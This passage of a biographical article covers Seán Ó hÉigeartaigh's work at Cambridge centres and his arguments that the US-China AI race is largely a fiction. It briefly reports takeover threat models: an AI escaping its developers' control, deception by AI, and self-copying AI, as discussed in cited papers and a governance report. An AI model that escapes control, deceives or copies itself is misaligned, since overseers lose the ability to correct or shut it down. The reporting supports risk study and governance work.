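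His second period in charge, from 2021, was temporary. During it, the centre secured funding for a permanent director from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. According to the institute's *University of Cambridge*, this funding covered the post for five years, and CSER could not have recruited a director of Connelly's calibre without it. Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, took over in July 2023. CSER announced that Ó hÉigeartaigh would stay on and concentrate more on AI governance and safety.

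Connelly left 18 months into his five-year term. His successor, Amadae, is a political scientist from the University of Helsinki who studies nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. CSER is now one of three centres in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which opened in November 2023 and also includes CFI. In May 2026 Cambridge and Helsinki launched a free textbook and open course on nuclear weapons. Amadae told the University of Cambridge that many people would help build a better future if they knew how, and that "it is up to us to help inform them".

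## Cambridge since 2016: AI governance and the case against an AI race

Ó hÉigeartaigh's work at FHI and CSER covered many subjects besides AI, but from 2015 he also helped create organisations that dealt only with AI. Much of his writing since then has been about whether the United States and China are racing to build the most powerful AI systems, and what could happen if people wrongly believe they are.

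### From a policy centre to AI: Futures and Responsibility

In 2015, according to CRASSH, Ó hÉigeartaigh co-developed the Strategic AI Research Centre, a £1 million AI policy centre that Cambridge shared with Oxford. That year he also worked on the plans for CFI, which grew out of CSER and opened in 2016 with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley.

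His biographies describe his part in CFI differently. CRASSH again uses "co-developed", while ai@cam, a Cambridge University initiative on AI, calls him a cofounder. The website of his own programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility, says more modestly that he helped to establish the centre. These descriptions are compatible, but none mentions a specific task, such as writing the grant application or hiring the first staff. He was running CSER at the time and had done this kind of work before, so he may well have played a large part, but "helped to establish" is the safest wording.

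Researchers at AI: Futures and Responsibility, the programme he now directs, study how AI might affect society in extreme or long-lasting ways, look for measures to reduce the risks, and work with governments, companies and other groups to put those measures into practice. Because nobody knows how AI will develop, they favour measures likely to help in a wide range of futures. This approach makes sense given his earlier finding that experts' forecasts of AI were unreliable.

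His other titles vary by source. CSaP lists him as a research affiliate of CSER, while ai@cam gives CFI as his department. The byline of an article he co-wrote for The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, calls him a professor at CFI. The website of a 2025 conference in Singapore mistakenly lists him as "Director" of CSER, a post Amadae had taken over the month before. His biography in the same entry correctly describes him as director of AI:FAR.

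### Three dangers in an AI race

In 2017 China's government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American officials and companies began to talk about a race. In 2018 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave, the philosopher who directed CFI, responded with *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which won a best paper prize at a conference on AI, ethics and society.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished three dangers that people tend to confuse. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes countries suspicious of each other and makes careful public debate look like a waste of time. If a race does begin, the competitors have a reason to cut corners on safety, and the rivalry could turn into open conflict whoever is ahead. If somebody wins, one company or country could gain far too much power.

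The distinction is useful because each danger calls for a different response. Governments might slow a real race by agreeing on limits and ways to verify them. If the race is imaginary, they first need better information about each other. An imaginary race can also become real, since a government that believes its rival is racing has a good reason to start racing itself.

### Who talks about a race, and why

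Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), this time arguing that the usual story about China was wrong. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a long passage, evidently from this paper, in which he argues that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still is one. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, but the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. The actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

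He has since worked with three co-authors on a longer history of the idea. One of them presented much of it in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer in May 2026. The article gives many examples of companies using China to argue for what they wanted. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting innovation in areas like facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, ran a website warning that it would give China the lead. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its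 AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data.

People who agree that there is an AI race have also used it to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, partly because it feared that whoever reached AGI first would gain a permanent advantage. David Sacks, who became President Trump's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Anthropic wants tighter export controls, while the chipmaker Nvidia calls them misguided and argues that America wins by sharing its technology.

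Some of the people who shaped the Biden policy came from Ó hÉigeartaigh's field. Jason Matheny, one of the officials whose work led to the export controls, had researched existential risk at FHI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that concentrates on global catastrophic risks, funded two of the think tanks that influenced the administration. Transformer discloses that the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder. The article is hardly an independent check on Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, since a collaborator of his wrote it, but its criticism does extend to Transformer's funder.

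This is good evidence that talk of a race has been profitable and politically useful, but it cannot show that the talk is false, because a company can benefit from a true warning. Transformer also accepts that some of the people who give the warning sincerely believe it. Ó hÉigeartaigh needs evidence from China to show that the race is a fiction.

### The evidence about China's aims

He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, set out much of that evidence in The Wire China in the second half of 2025. They concluded that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". Most of the government's influential advisers doubted AGI was close, and thought current methods were a promising step towards it but probably not enough to reach it. China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and it was unclear whether they wanted it.

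According to the article, China's leaders wanted economic growth. They are trying to move away from an economy built on cheap exports, and they hope that widespread use of AI will help. When Chinese companies released models in 2024 that matched Western ones, the government responded with the AI+ Initiative, a plan to spread AI through the economy. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a huge state project to build AGI.

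The Transformer article adds evidence from 2026. The AI+ plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI, but only promises to "explore development paths" for it. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies that become valuable as more people use them. A state that wanted to build AGI quickly would also need to gather its scarce computing power in one place, and the Chinese government has made no concerted move to do this.

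This last piece of evidence is probably the most useful. Governments can leave a secret project out of a published plan, but diverting so many chips from the companies that need them would be difficult to hide. The comparison of spending is weaker. Transformer contrasts the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI raised in funding rounds, plus its stock market flotation, with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. But Zhipu is a start-up, so the comparison leaves out whatever large companies such as Alibaba spend from their own revenue.

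China also has a record on safety that accounts of an AI race tend to leave out. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point to work on a national AI law, a 2024 proposal for a system of AI security oversight, and a Chinese counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. They admit obstacles to cooperation. American officials object to political censorship in Chinese models and to Chinese companies' influence on facial recognition standards. The network of national safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke expect rivalry to continue and want the governments to keep it within safe limits.

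### The case for racing

Supporters of an American lead can accept most of these facts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in a widely read 2024 essay that the Chinese Communist Party would eventually "wake up" to AGI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. On this view, what China's leaders want today is a poor guide to what they will want once the technology is proven. The United States would need a lead by then, and it would be too late to start building one, so holding back now would be a gamble with very high stakes.

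China could change course. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, China produces about half of the world's AI researchers, installs 54% of its industrial robots and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. The think tank uses these figures to argue that the United States is focusing on the wrong kind of competition, and that denying China chips cannot offset these strengths. But those strengths would also help China's government if it decided to pursue AGI.

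American pressure may also partly explain China's restraint. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less money, so betting everything on ever larger models would make little sense for them. If that is right, the export controls may be one reason China is not racing, and lifting them could change its aims. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence about official plans does not answer this point, because it shows only what China chose under those limits.

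A better reply from his supporters is that a lead might be worth less than it seems. Two legal scholars writing in Lawfare object that AI competition, unlike a race, has no finish line. Knowledge about AI also leaks, since competitors can copy a model's methods or train their own models on its answers. This reply holds even if China wants AGI as badly as the United States does.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper and goes further. It warns that the United States could lose the race or provoke a conflict that might turn nuclear, or that the competitors could build an AI that escapes their control, in which case "AI itself wins the race". It argues that only Washington seems to be promoting a race to superintelligence so far, but that China may yet feel compelled to join.

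Ó hÉigeartaigh has the same fear. Transformer quotes him calling the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling, and adding that "the world should not be lost on the basis of a fiction."

### What happened in autumn 2026

In May 2026 Transformer reported that the United States and China were considering official talks about AI. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reported that the United States had announced a dialogue with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI under human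 control.

These talks support Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that China was willing to discuss the risks. They also suggest that he and Loke were a little too pessimistic about the damage done by race rhetoric, since it did not stop the two governments from meeting. But the talks produced only a promise of guardrails, without details, which is not evidence that either country has slowed down.

*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (Qiushi, November 2026), an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The essay complicates his argument, because in 2025 he and Loke had relied partly on the fact that most Chinese advisers thought AGI was a long way off. If official opinion has changed, that evidence is out of date. Leaders who take superintelligence this seriously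 have more reason to want an agreement, but also more reason to want to reach superintelligence first.

### Working with Chinese researchers

Ó hÉigeartaigh has also tried to build this cooperation. CSaP reports that he leads several projects with researchers in China and elsewhere and co-chairs the International AI Governance Programme of the World AI Conference, a large annual event in Shanghai.

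The best evidence outside his biographies comes from the World Internet Conference, a different Chinese body with a similar name. Its *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) both name him as co-lead of the conference's AI safety and governance programme with Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Ó hÉigeartaigh may hold similar posts at both conferences, or his biographies may name the wrong one.

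The 2026 publication is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose or specialised systems of the time. It divides the risks into five groups. Crime and other misuse, false information, and failures in critical systems are already causing harm. Effects on jobs, education and society are building up more slowly. The last group is catastrophic and existential risks, which include losing control of highly autonomous systems, deception by AI, and AI that copies itself. According to the publication, people still understand too little about what could trigger such a catastrophe. It recommends that developers test for dangerous abilities before release, decide in advance which results would be unacceptable, and keep the ability to shut a system down.

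The writers also used public information to assess how well 24 countries had prepared for these risks by the end of August 2026, scoring each on 22 indicators in areas such as law, technical testing and international cooperation. Most countries had done fairly well at setting up institutions but were weaker at testing systems and checking that developers followed the rules. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The method favours governments that publish a lot, and it measures whether arrangements exist more than whether they work. The writers warn against using the results to rank countries.

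Ó hÉigeartaigh's influence on the text is uncertain. He is not in the writing group, whose members all came from the conference itself and from Chinese universities and institutes. The wider list of contributors is more international, and includes people from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, the British computer scientist Wendy Hall, and staff of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Experts from the Chinese companies were therefore willing to contribute to a document that treats loss of control as a serious possibility. But the document does not represent the position of any contributor or country, so it commits nobody to anything. It also leaves out military AI, which is central to many American fears about China.

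There is less evidence about his other international work. SCAI (2025), the website of the Singapore conference on AI safety, lists him as a participant in April 2025 but does not describe his contribution. CSaP says that he has advised the OECD, the United Nations, the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group) and the British government, up to ministerial level. The Singapore website repeats this claim word for word, so it is not independent confirmation. Neither page names the ministers, gives dates or identifies a decision that his advice changed.
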